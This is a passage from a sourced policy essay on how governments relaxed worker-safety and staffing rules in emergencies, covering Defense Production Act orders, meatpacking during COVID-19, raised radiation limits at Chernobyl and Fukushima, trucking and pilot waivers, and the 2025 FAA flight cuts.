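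A president who ordered operators out of a control room that Congress had told companies to staff would be in that weakest position, unless the staffing law or another statute contained a waiver clause. The steel case reached the Court because the owners objected to Truman's seizure, but a company that wanted to automate would welcome the order, so the operators or their union would have to sue. They would need to act fast, because a company can dismiss a shift in less than the eight weeks the Court took to stop Truman, which was quick for a case of this size.

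### The list of essential workers

In March 2020 governors were closing workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19 and had to decide who could still leave home to work. On 19 March the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of essential critical infrastructure workers to help governors decide. The list included power-plant operators, water-treatment staff, truckers and meatpackers.

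A second version, issued nine days later, described the list as "advisory in nature" and not a federal directive. The list took effect only where a state or city wrote it into an order, as many did. In those places, listed workers could travel to work while others had to stay home.

The list exempted people from a restriction but did not compel anyone to work. American essential workers in 2020 could legally quit, unlike British workers under the Essential Work Orders, but the list did not guarantee their wages or protect them from dismissal. Workers who stayed home out of fear could lose their jobs, and in late April Iowa officials warned that workers who refused to return would generally also lose their unemployment benefits.

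Being on the list could also mean less protection from infection. People exposed to the virus were supposed to quarantine for 14 days. On 8 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relaxed this guidance for critical infrastructure workers, whose posts the government thought it couldn't leave empty. Those without symptoms could stay on the job after an exposure if they wore masks and their employers checked their temperatures.

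### The meatpacking order

By late April 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks had closed or slowed many of the largest US meatpacking plants, where workers stand close together on fast production lines. Some plants had shut under pressure from local health officials. On 28 April, President Trump signed Executive Order 13917, which newspapers widely reported as an order for the plants to stay open.

The order's text was narrower. Trump declared meat and poultry to be critical materials under Title I and gave his Title I powers over them to Sonny Perdue, the Secretary of Agriculture. He told Perdue to take "all appropriate action" to keep processors operating, consistent with guidance from the CDC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The order did not direct any company to open a plant or any worker to go to work, and it did not suspend any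 safety law. Perdue could have then issued binding orders to particular firms, but he never did.

Companies and agencies still made heavy use of it. On the same day, the Labor Department announced that local authorities could not rely on the federal guidance to close a plant or impose different procedures. It also said that if workers sued an employer that had tried in good faith to follow the guidance, it would consider supporting the employer in court. The guidance was full of qualifications such as "if feasible", so good faith was not hard to show. A week later, Perdue wrote to governors and companies urging them to reopen closed plants, and hinted at further action under the Act if they didn't.

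The meat industry had helped shape the order. In 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published emails showing that lawyers for Tyson Foods had drafted a proposed version, which reached the Agriculture Department about a week before Trump signed the final order.

Local officials, however, kept their legal powers, and some used them. In August 2020 the health department of Merced County, California, ordered the closure of a Foster Farms chicken plant where eight workers had died. It delayed the closure for two days after federal officials became involved, but the plant then closed for about a week. Federal safety law also still applied, though it was weakly enforced. That September OSHA fined Smithfield Foods $13,494 over its pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where nearly 1,300 workers had caught the virus and four had died.

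### Faster lines

Regulators did relax one binding rule, but under a power other than the Defense Production Act. The Agriculture Department's inspection service normally limits chicken plants to 140 birds a minute. In April 2020 it gave 15 plants waivers to run at up to 175. The pandemic was the occasion for the waivers, but their legal basis was the service's own regulations and a policy it had announced in 2018. Running faster requires more people on the line or more work from each of them, and both make it harder to keep people apart.

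The higher speeds have outlasted the emergency. In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down part of a 2019 rule that had removed speed limits in many pork plants, because the Department had refused to consider the effect on workers. The Department then let some plants run faster on a trial basis. In 2025 it extended the pork and poultry waivers and said it would write higher speeds into permanent rules. This looks like an emergency measure becoming permanent, although the companies had wanted faster lines well before 2020.

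### What the courts held

Workers at a Smithfield plant in Milan, Missouri, had sued days before Trump's order, asking a federal court to make the company space them out and give them time to wash their hands. On 5 May the judge dismissed the case because he thought OSHA and the Agriculture Department should oversee the plant, and he cited the executive order as a reason. The order had helped an employer in court within a week of its signing, although it didn't change any rule the employer had to follow.

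When families of dead workers sued, Tyson argued that federal courts should hear the cases because it had kept its plants open at the direction of the federal government. It cited the president's order, the essential-worker list and earlier federal statements urging critical workers to keep to their normal schedules. Two appeals courts rejected the argument, the Eighth Circuit in December 2021 and the Fifth Circuit in July 2022. The Fifth Circuit found that Tyson had received, at most, strong encouragement from the government.

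These rulings decided which courts would hear the claims, not whether Tyson was liable. They also leave open what would have happened if Perdue had issued a binding order. A company that had obeyed such an order could have made a much stronger argument under section 707.

### Infections around the plants

*Livestock plants and COVID-19 transmission* (Taylor, Boulos and Almond, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020) estimates how much the plants spread the virus. It compares US counties that had large meat plants with counties that didn't, adjusting for population density and other differences that might affect infection.

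By 21 July 2020, counties with plants had four to six more cases per thousand people than would be expected without the plants, or 51 to 75% above the baseline rate. Nationally, the researchers associated the plants with 236,000 to 310,000 extra cases, or 6 to 8% of the US total, and with 4,300 to 5,200 deaths, or 3 to 4%. Most of those infected probably never worked in a plant, since the CDC had counted only about 16,000 infected workers, at 239 plants, by the end of May.

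The study also found that counties where a plant closed temporarily had fewer later cases than similar counties where the plants kept running, and that counties whose plants had permission to run faster lines had more cases.

The comparison of counties can't prove that the plants caused all the extra cases. Meatpacking towns may differ in ways the data missed, such as crowded housing or shared rides to work, and health officials tested more people where they already knew of an outbreak. More testing is a less likely explanation for the extra deaths. The result for line speeds is weaker, because few plants had waivers and the researchers knew which plants were allowed to run faster but not which ones did. They also didn't estimate the effect of Trump's order, since many plants would have reopened without it.

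Even so, most of the harm seems to have occurred outside the plants. That is a reason not to let a company and its workers agree between themselves to waive a safety rule, as Britain's 1942 law let them do with craft customs.

### Munitions and energy in 2026

According to Neenan and Nicastro, agencies used Title I at least 73 times in the pandemic up to September 2021, mostly to obtain medical supplies. The Trump administration has since turned to the Act for weapons and energy. In 2026, an AI developer was also threatened with the Act's use.

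The war with Iran used up missiles quickly. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cited an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States might have spent more than half its stock of four critical munitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied there was a crisis, though he had testified that replacing the munitions used in the war could take "months to years".

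In June Trump signed a memorandum that gave Hegseth the power to set up voluntary agreements among munitions firms. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, the aim was to let them collaborate in ways that regulators might otherwise treat as anti-competitive. For instance, two missile makers that depend on the same supplier of rocket motors could discuss how to share its output. Officials had been preparing the arrangement for about nine months, so it was not a sudden wartime measure. It relaxes antitrust law for the firms that join but doesn't change the limits on how many people and how much explosive a building can hold, or how long a shift can last.

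The energy projects use Title III money, which Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced to $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025. By late October 2026, the Energy Department had announced up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Several announcements took place in districts with close congressional races.

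New York officials have opposed the pipeline. The grant can help pay for it, but Title III does not let the Energy Department exempt the builders from required permits. The Department would need an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to lift a coal plant's pollution limits.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, counts two lapses in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

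Since then Congress has renewed the Act for short periods. In November 2025 it set an expiry date of 30 January 2026, and a month later it moved the date to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap funding law at the start of September, and it extended the defense production powers (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The temporary parts of the Act, including priority orders and Title III funding, were therefore in force in late October 2026. In *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), Legal 500 expected Congress to face the December deadline and many others after the November elections.

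The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that never expire, including those on the liability shield and voluntary agreements. If Congress let the rest lapse, the president would lose the power to give orders, but companies would keep their protections.

A bill before the House would extend the temporary parts to September 2031 and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could issue priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The new condition would rule out some peacetime uses, but it would hardly restrain a president at war, who can declare a national emergency himself. Presidents can also renew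 a declaration for decades, as they have done every year with the one Jimmy Carter issued over Iran in 1979.

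## Raised radiation limits at Chernobyl and Fukushima

After the two worst accidents at nuclear power plants, the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 and the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns of March 2011, the Soviet and Japanese governments let workers absorb several times the radiation that ordinary rules allowed. Machines had failed at both plants, and people had to enter areas that the ordinary limits would have kept them out of.

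### Doses and limits

The gray measures the radiation energy absorbed by each kilogram of body tissue. The sievert adjusts this for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the exposed organs. For the gamma rays that gave most cleanup workers their dose, a figure in milligrays (mGy) is roughly the same in millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert). People receive an average of 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources and about 10 mSv from a CT scan, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR).

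A dose of one gray or more in a short time can cause acute radiation syndrome, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Smaller doses may cause cancer years later. There is reasonable evidence of extra cancers when a large population receives more than 100 mSv at once, but no conclusive evidence in adults at much smaller doses.

Japanese nuclear workers are ordinarily limited to 50 mSv in a year and 100 mSv over five years (NucNet, *Japan's NRA To Increase Radiation Limit For Nuclear Workers In Emergencies*, 2015). American workers may also receive 50 mSv a year, but the limit for the public is 1 mSv. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that workers are paid for their exposure and formally accept the risk.

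People dealing with an accident have a separate, higher radiation dose limit because they may have to rescue someone or prevent a larger release. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice many governments follow, recommends no dose limit for informed volunteers on a rescue if the benefit to others outweighs the volunteers' own risk. *ICRP Recommendations and Responses of the Japanese Government* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, lists this advice alongside the country's emergency limit, which was 100 mSv before the Fukushima accident.

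### The cleanup at Chernobyl

About 600 people responded at Chernobyl on the first day, including plant staff and firefighters. Of these, 134 developed acute radiation syndrome, and 28 died of it within four months. A dose limit could hardly have protected them, because most had no instrument that could measure such high radiation.

Over the next four years, more than 500,000 others, known as liquidators, decontaminated the site and built a shelter, the sarcophagus, over the ruined reactor. Many were soldiers or reservists. The authorities set a limit of 250 mGy for most of them in 1986 and lowered it as radiation levels fell. At the time, according to Hansard (1988), the ICRP recommended that no one receive more than 250 mSv in a lifetime from planned exposures above the annual limit. A liquidator could receive that much in a few weeks, or in minutes on the worst jobs.

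| Year | Limit for most workers | Average recorded dose | Workers with a recorded dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 250 mGy | about 150 mGy | 35% |
| 1987 | 100 mGy | about 100 mGy | 64% |
| 1988–1990 | 50 mGy a year | 40–50 mGy | about the same as in 1987 |

Chernobyl dose records are poorest for 1986, the most dangerous year. Few soldiers had their own dosimeter. Officers often gave one to a single member of a group and recorded his reading for everyone, or estimated the dose beforehand from the radiation level and the planned length of the job. UNSCEAR estimates that doses could be wrong by a factor of up to three when a group shared a dosimeter and up to five when officers estimated them in advance.

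In 1987 the average recorded dose was about equal to the limit, so either many workers exceeded it or the records are wrong, and both may be true. Many recorded doses were round figures or very close to the limit, which suggests that some clerks wrote down the limit instead of a measurement. However, Ukrainian studies of soldiers' records found that 90 to 95% were probably not falsified, but that they overstated doses by a factor of about two.

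These errors make it harder to tell how the raised limit affected people's health. UNSCEAR found signs of more leukemia and cataracts among liquidators with higher doses, though the leukemia evidence was not conclusive. The evidence on other cancers was mixed. Liquidators have yearly medical examinations, so doctors are more likely to find small tumors in them than in other people.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Assessments for Workers and the Population Following the Chernobyl Accident* reports no evidence of increased risk among Chernobyl workers who received less than 150 mGy. That dose is well below the 1986 limit, so the finding doesn't show that the limit was safe. A 2005 international review projected that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation, many of them plant staff and emergency workers, according to HealthDay's *Chernobyl Legacy Not as Dark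 as Feared* (2005). UNSCEAR later declined to make such projections for people with low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

### Clearing the roof

The explosion had thrown graphite and fuel from the reactor core onto the neighboring roofs. The authorities wanted this debris back inside the ruined reactor before builders closed the sarcophagus, and they could not safely restart the reactor next door until the roofs were cleared.

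The Soviets tried machines first at Chernobyl. Engineers had seen little need for radiation-resistant robots before 1986, and Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor* (2023) describes how they rushed to develop and deploy them. The tour company ChernobylX (2021) quotes Valery Legasov, a chemist who helped lead the Soviet response, on why the robots failed. They could not cope with large, irregular surfaces, and on even ground the radiation destroyed their electronics, usually the control modules. Ordinary bulldozers with lead-lined cabs worked better on the ground but could not be used on roofs.

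Machines cleared some of the roof. Chernobyl Story, a popular history site, credits the STR-1, a modified Soviet lunar rover, with a vital role there. But Anderson reported in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* that the Soviet official in charge of decontamination later admitted his country had to abandon machines and use human labor. The official blamed bureaucratic ineptness and the lack of a cooperation agreement for the failure to use American robots, though it is not known whether those would have lasted longer.

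In September 1986 the army sent men with shovels and homemade lead armor to clean the roof at Chernobyl. History vs. Hollywood's *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof* puts the number of these "biorobots", as people called them, at 3,828. General Nikolai Tarakanov, who commanded the work, told RTD, a Russian documentary channel, that his soldiers could receive 20 rem (200 mSv), which he called the wartime maximum.

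Officers rationed this dose by time. A man's longest stay was his permitted dose divided by the dose rate where he stood. Instruments at the time measured radiation in roentgens, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives a dose of roughly 10 mSv. Ignoring the lead armor, a soldier would reach 200 mSv:

- in 2 minutes at 600 roentgens an hour;
- in 24 seconds at 3,000 roentgens an hour;
- in about 7 seconds at 10,000 roentgens an hour.

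Gizmodo's *A Museum of Robotic Equipment* says radiation on the roof reached 3,000 roentgens an hour at times and 10,000 in some areas. It puts the longest anyone could stay at 40 seconds, while History vs. Hollywood puts it at two minutes. Both could be right for different parts of the roof. Either limit gave a man time to run out, throw a shovelful or two over the edge and run back.

Sharing the work among thousands of men kept almost all of them well below the dose that causes acute sickness, but did much less to prevent cancer. If each extra millisievert adds the same small risk, as regulators usually assume, dividing a dose among more people does not change the expected number of cancers, and the radiation each person receives on the way in and out may increase it. Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit* gives the average dose on the roof of the third unit as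 10 rem, or 100 mSv. If that held for all 3,828 men, the usual estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert would imply about 19 deaths. The true figure could be much lower or higher, and no study could distinguish those deaths from the cancer deaths that such a group would have had anyway.

British military rules now prohibit employers from using dose sharing as a primary means of protection. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 392 Pt 2 Chapter 4* (2020) tells them to put better engineering or different working methods first, but at Chernobyl the engineering had already failed.

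### Opening the vents at Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi and cut off cooling to three reactors. In Unit 1, steam and hydrogen built up inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. The operators had to vent some of the gas because a burst containment would release far more radioactive material than venting would.

Operators could normally have opened the vent line from the control room. One of its valves had an electric motor, and another used compressed air supplied through electrical controls. Neither worked without power, so someone had to go into the dark reactor building and open them by hand.

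The shift supervisors formed three teams of two from the more senior men and kept the younger operators back. On the morning of 12 March the first team reached the motor-driven valve and cranked it partly open. The second team set out for the air-driven valve but turned back because the radiation near it could have taken them over 100 mSv, which was still the legal limit. The third team did not go in. Workers later connected a portable air compressor from outside, and the pressure fell that afternoon. About an hour later a hydrogen explosion destroyed the top of the building.

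Venting depended on an operator walking to the valve only because the power had failed. Automation made that walk unnecessary on ordinary days, but the plant still needed people who knew where the valve was and could turn it. A law on required posts could miss such jobs if it covered only routine work.

### The limit rises to 250 mSv

On 14 March, two days after the venting, Japan's health ministry raised the emergency limit at the plant from 100 to 250 mSv (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2025). The old limit came from an ordinance under the Industrial Safety and Health Act of 1972, and the ministry made an exception to it with a second ordinance. The Radiation Council, the government's expert advisers, agreed by e-mail. They acted quickly because a 100 mSv limit could have left the plant short of workers, according to *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to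 250 millisieverts*.

The ministry said it had weighed the risk to workers' health against the protection of residents' lives and property. Yasui (2014), one of the ministry's radiation officials, explained in the talk *Temporary Increase in the Emergency Exposure Dose Limit* that the higher limit applied only at the plant and only in unavoidable circumstances. At first, though, it covered all emergency work there.

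Six workers exceeded even the raised limit of 250 mSv, and the highest dose was nearly 680 mSv. All six worked for the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Most of their exposure came from radioactive iodine they breathed in during the first days. The old limit would not have prevented these doses, because nobody measured what the men had inhaled until weeks later. About 170 of the roughly 20,000 people who worked at the site that year received more than 100 mSv.

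The ministry later listed 22 problems with how it and TEPCO had protected workers. There were too few dosimeters, workers used respirators improperly, and TEPCO gave new workers too little training and was late in telling people their doses.

The exception ended in stages. From 1 November 2011 the 100 mSv limit applied again to new workers, except in cases the minister defined. On 16 December, once the government considered the reactors stable, the ministry repealed the exception altogether, nine months after it began.

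### Could the staff leave?

By the night of 14 March, Unit 2's cooling had also failed, and its containment seemed likely to rupture. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, called ministers about withdrawing staff. They understood him to mean everyone, which would have left nobody to cool three damaged reactors and the pools of used fuel. Before dawn, Prime Minister Naoto Kan went to the company's Tokyo headquarters and told its managers that withdrawal was out of the question.

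That morning about 650 people left for another nuclear plant several miles away, and about 70 stayed. TEPCO maintained that it had meant to move only the people it didn't need. A parliamentary commission accepted this in 2012 and blamed Shimizu's vague wording for the misunderstanding. A private inquiry the same year found TEPCO's account unconvincing and credited Kan with keeping the crew in place. In 2014 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that most of those who left had disobeyed the plant manager, but later retracted the story.

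It isn't clear that Kan could have legally forced private employees to risk their lives. Those who remained were under enormous pressure to stay, but no law like Britain's Essential Work Orders required them to. Like the Betteshanger miners, they also had leverage because nobody could replace them.

### A permanent exception

In 2015 Japan added the higher limit to its regular rules, effective 1 April 2016. The emergency limit remains 100 mSv, but in a severe nuclear accident the health minister can raise it to as much as 250 mSv. *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019) attributes the change to the many problems with setting and applying the limit in 2011.

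Only workers with special training can work under the higher limit. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which wrote matching rules for plant operators, also requires workers to state in writing that they are willing to do so after learning about the risks. Employers must arrange monthly medical checks during the work, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Opinions on the Draft Ministerial Ordinance to Revise Part of the Ordinance*, which answers public comments. The ministry's *Guidelines on Maintaining and Improving Health of Emergency Workers* provide for cancer screening even after a worker leaves the job.

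On a loose reading, the emergency limit worked like a ratchet. Officials hurriedly raised it to 250 mSv in 2011, withdrew the increase nine months later, and then made the same figure permanent. The next government will have to defend using the higher limit but not raising it. Plant managers might also count on each worker being allowed to receive 250 mSv and spend less on remote-controlled valves and robots.

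The new rule looks more like a planned exception than a ratchet. The government left the ordinary limit unchanged and wrote the rule in calm conditions, after inviting public comment. It also added training and consent requirements, which the 2011 order lacked. The case for a ratchet would be stronger if a minister raised the limit above 250 mSv in the next accident, or applied it to work that could wait. A law on required posts could copy this approach by stating in advance who may relax it, how far and on what conditions.

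### Consent under pressure

The argument for raising the limit is that it lets workers do more to protect the people living near the plant. Tens of thousands lived near Fukushima, and a larger release could have made a much wider area uninhabitable. By the same 5% estimate, a worker who received the full 250 mSv would add a little over one percentage point to his lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Many people would accept that risk to prevent a disaster. In 2011 hundreds of retired engineers and other older people in Japan offered to take younger workers' places, reasoning that they would probably die of something else before a radiation-induced cancer could develop.

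Consent means less when people are badly informed or can't easily refuse. Chernobyl History calls the men on the roof "volunteer servicemen", but they were under military command, and it is unclear what would have happened to a soldier who declined. At Fukushima the workers were civilians, but some didn't know the conditions of their contracts, and many learned late how much radiation they had already received. A person who doesn't know his dose so far can't judge whether to accept more. Japan's requirement of written consent before an accident deals with part of this problem, but it may not help much during one, when withdrawing consent would leave colleagues short-handed.

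A fixed limit protects people who would find it hard to refuse. The two operators who turned back from the air-driven valve did not have to say they were afraid or explain why their lives mattered more than the vent, because the rule already set how far they should go. Two days later the limit was 250 mSv, and operators in the same position would have been expected to go on.

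## Waivers for truckers, pilots and hospitals since 2020

In 2011 Japan raised its radiation limit for workers at a single power station, but the suspensions that began with the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020 covered whole industries. They also put many people besides the workers at risk, since a tired truck driver can kill someone in another car and an overloaded nurse can miss a patient's decline.

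### Longer hours for truckers

A driver carrying freight between US states may ordinarily drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, as FreightWaves' *FMCSA waives hours-of-service rules for truckers hauling heating fuel* explains. All of that driving must fall within 14 hours of starting work, including any time spent waiting at a loading dock. Drivers also have a weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours on duty.

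The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which sets these limits, has an emergency exception in its regulations. When a governor or the agency declares a regional emergency, drivers bringing direct help can exceed the limits without applying for permission. From 1992 the exception also freed them from other rules, including those on medical certificates and vehicle inspections, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA cuts back on relief for drivers during emergencies*.

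On 13 March 2020 FMCSA declared a nationwide emergency, which Work Truck's *DOT Issues Emergency Declaration for Commercial Vehicles Delivering Coronavirus Relief* (2020) called a historic first. Drivers carrying medical supplies, disinfectant or food for emergency restocking no longer had to stop after 11 hours, and the agency set no other maximum. By late 2021, an FMCSA extension (2021) required drivers returning to ordinary work to take a 10-hour break once their total time reached 14 hours.

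FMCSA renewed the declaration every few months and changed the list of goods as it went. The relief lapsed on 15 October 2022, after 31 months. Two days later the agency still had not confirmed that the relief had ended, according to Land Line's *FMCSA’s COVID-19 emergency declaration expires without extension*. Land Line is the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks.

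For the first 17 months, nobody had to report using the relief. FMCSA then required trucking companies to report monthly, and received an average of 477 reports a month between September 2021 and February 2022, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of an Approved Information Collection* (2022). Most of the trips carried groceries or livestock and its feed. Use of the relief for COVID-19 medical supplies and protective supplies such as masks fell by almost half between October 2021 and July 2022, according to an FMCSA notice in the Federal Register (2022). In the same notice, two and a half years into the emergency, the agency asked the public whether the relief had affected safety.

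FMCSA knew of only two crashes under the emergency declaration, according to Land Line's *FMCSA reports two crashes under emergency declaration since March 2020*. Both involved propane delivery trucks with tired drivers. One driver fell asleep, rolled his truck and suffered minor injuries, and the other backed into a building.

FMCSA had heard about the two crashes only from state officials or the carriers, so it may have missed others. Two would be a very good record if the count were complete. It was also unclear how long either driver had been on the road. Unlike Vernon, who had the munitions factories' wage records, FMCSA had no record of hours and crashes for drivers using the relief, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate.

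National crash figures can't show how the trucking waivers affected safety, because the pandemic changed traffic too much. *COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes* cites tracking data showing that commercial vehicles drove 20% fewer miles in the five weeks after 13 March 2020, while the miles they drove above the speed limit rose by 17%. FMCSA also permanently loosened some of its ordinary rules on drivers' hours in 2020. In its first report to Congress on those changes, the agency found crashes and deaths mostly flat but warned that the pandemic and the emergency relief might have distorted the trends, according to CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes*.

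Hernandez and Velasquez (2021), in *Measuring the Impacts of COVID-19 on the Trucking Industry*, surveyed 520 people, of whom 243 thought the roads had become safer during the pandemic. Emptier roads could explain that answer, so drivers' opinions don't settle whether longer hours made them more dangerous either.

### From 30 days to 14 and back

In 2023 FMCSA narrowed the automatic exception. Regional declarations would relax only the limits on drivers' hours, because drivers doing relief work were "not authorized to overlook other important safety requirements", according to FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023). This relief would end after 14 days instead of 30 unless the agency extended it. A presidential declaration still triggered 30 days of broader relief, as Truckinginfo's *FMCSA limits scope of emergency regulatory waivers* noted.

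The drivers' association and the propane industry petitioned against the shorter period, arguing that FMCSA hadn't produced enough evidence for it. In January 2026 FMCSA (2026) proposed restoring the 30-day period, and a final rule published on 5 October restored it, according to Land Line's *FMCSA finalizes emergency relief rule* (2026). FreightWaves' *FMCSA to restore trucking’s emergency relief window* reported that the agency had sometimes decided on extensions so close to the 14-day deadline that carriers couldn't tell how long the relief would last. But the new rule left the other 2023 restriction in place, so a governor's declaration still doesn't automatically excuse a driver from vehicle inspections.

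An agency can also prolong short-term relief by extending it. In late 2025 FMCSA refused propane haulers a winter-long exemption because, given the hazardous cargo and the breadth of the request, it couldn't determine that safety would be at least as good under the exemption (Overdrive's *No winter-long HOS waiver for propane haulers*). But on 12 December, after a refinery outage and bad weather, it relaxed the driving limit for propane and other heating fuels in several eastern states. It extended that order repeatedly, eventually to 14 March 2026 (Land Line's *Fuel waiver for eastern U.S. extended* (2026)). In February its regional orders covered 21 states (Land Line's *Fuel issues persist, more relief needed* (2026)), and propane haulers in those states got relief for much of the winter, a few weeks at a time.

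### Fuel and fertilizer during the war with Iran

The war with Iran brought broader waivers. Truckers News' *FMCSA grants waiver for truckers to address shortage of farm fertilizer* (2026) links the first to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had restricted fertilizer shipments. From 26 May to 26 August 2026, the waiver exempted drivers hauling fertilizer in 35 states from the usual limits on hours, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FMCSA Grants Temporary Hours-of-Service Relief for Fertilizer Transportation* (2026). It also exempted them from using the electronic devices that normally record their hours, which made it harder to check afterwards how long they had driven.

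A nationwide waiver for gasoline and diesel haulers followed on 16 September, when diesel reached a record average of $6.29 a gallon. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers* that drivers could work 16 hours in 24 instead of 14. Garner-Bunch reports in *FMCSA grants temporary HOS waiver for gasoline and diesel haulers* that they can spend all 16 hours driving. If so, Shepardson's comparison understates the change, because the ordinary driving limit is 11 hours.

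The waiver came with several compensating measures:

- In every 24 hours, the driver must spend at least 6 consecutive hours in the truck's sleeping compartment, or 8 off duty if it has none.
- A driver who asks for rest must get at least 10 consecutive hours off.
- Carriers with a "conditional" safety rating, which indicates weaknesses in their safety management, can't take part.
- Carriers must tell FMCSA how many drivers used the waiver if it asks, according to Land Line's *Record fuel prices drive hours-of-service relief* (2026).

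The last condition is weaker than the pandemic's monthly reports. A count of drivers won't show how long they drove or whether they crashed.

The law allows FMCSA to grant such waivers only if it finds that safety is likely to be at least as good as without them. FMCSA (2026) made that finding for its fertilizer waiver. The waiver's rest requirements and exclusion of poorly rated carriers give the finding some support, but the agency had learned little from the pandemic about how safely people drive beyond 11 hours.

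In October FMCSA added ethanol and some mixed loads of heating oil to the fuel waiver. It left out propane and jet fuel for farm operations, which the fuel sellers' trade group had also requested (Harris, 2026, *FMCSA HOS Waiver Expanded for Heating Oil & Ethanol*). The end date stayed at 16 December, and in early December Land Line's *High water, high fuel costs* (2026) still reported that the waiver would run to the middle of the month.

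### Pilots out of practice

While truckers worked longer in 2020, airline pilots had too little flying to do. To fly for a US airline, a pilot must normally have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. Pilots must also repeat their training at set intervals and renew their medical certificates, which last six months for a captain aged 40 or over. These rules became hard to follow in the spring of 2020 because most flights had stopped, doctors were busy, and simulator sessions put two pilots and an instructor together in a small cabin.

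On 30 April 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a special regulation that extended expiring medical certificates and gave private pilots and some commercial pilots more time to meet requirements for recent flying practice. It gave airlines separate exemptions for recurrent training and for the rule that pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. European regulators granted similar extensions.

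Some of this relief came with safeguards. Private pilots could postpone the flight review due every two years by three months, but only if they had recently flown at least 10 hours as pilot in command and had taken some online safety courses. No pilot could fly with a medical problem they knew made them unfit. Later versions of the FAA rule counted the extra months from each pilot's own due date, so the postponed examinations didn't all fall due at once.

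Pilots soon showed signs of having lost practice. Reuters reported in July 2020 that unstable approaches had risen from 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 in May, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. In an unstable approach, a plane comes in too fast, too high or otherwise badly positioned. Light traffic may explain part of the rise, because controllers could offer shortcuts that left crews less time to slow down and descend.

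The *Los Angeles Times* found at least a dozen reports in NASA's confidential reporting system in which US airline crews blamed their mistakes on lack of practice. One pilot had tried to take off with the parking brake on. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't be used to calculate an error rate.

In September 2020, a Lion Air jet veered off the runway while landing at Medan, Indonesia. Investigators found that the captain had flown for less than three hours in the previous 90 days and that the first officer hadn't flown since 1 February. This doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the accident.

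An earlier experiment gives a better idea of which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand and read their instruments, though they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was, working out the next step and recognizing a failed instrument.

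That result is discouraging for a law on required posts, because an operator could occupy the post every day and still gradually lose the ability to take over. The 90-day rule partly remedies this by requiring practice as well as presence, but regulators relaxed it in 2020.

### Cutting flights for lack of controllers

The FAA handled a shortage of air traffic controllers very differently in November 2025. Congress had not funded the government since 1 October, so controllers had to work without pay. Many were already on compulsory overtime because the agency was understaffed. Federal employees can't legally strike, but growing numbers of controllers called in sick.

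On 6 November the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, starting at 4% the next day and rising to 10% a week later. The cuts never went beyond 6%. Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November, controllers returned, and the FAA lifted the order on 17 November.

The agency reduced traffic to what the available controllers could manage, rather than asking each of them to handle more planes. It had strong reasons for caution, because a midair collision over Washington had killed 67 people that January. Some Democrats suspected that the administration also wanted the cancellations to pressure Congress, and asked to see the safety data behind the order.

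Whatever the motive, this is a rare example of a government keeping its staffing standards and reducing output instead. It was also a relatively easy case, since the FAA canceled a small share of flights for ten days in peacetime. The agency had no machine that could take over the controllers' work. A government short of electricity during a war would find a similar cut much harder to accept.

### Nurses' patients and federal waivers

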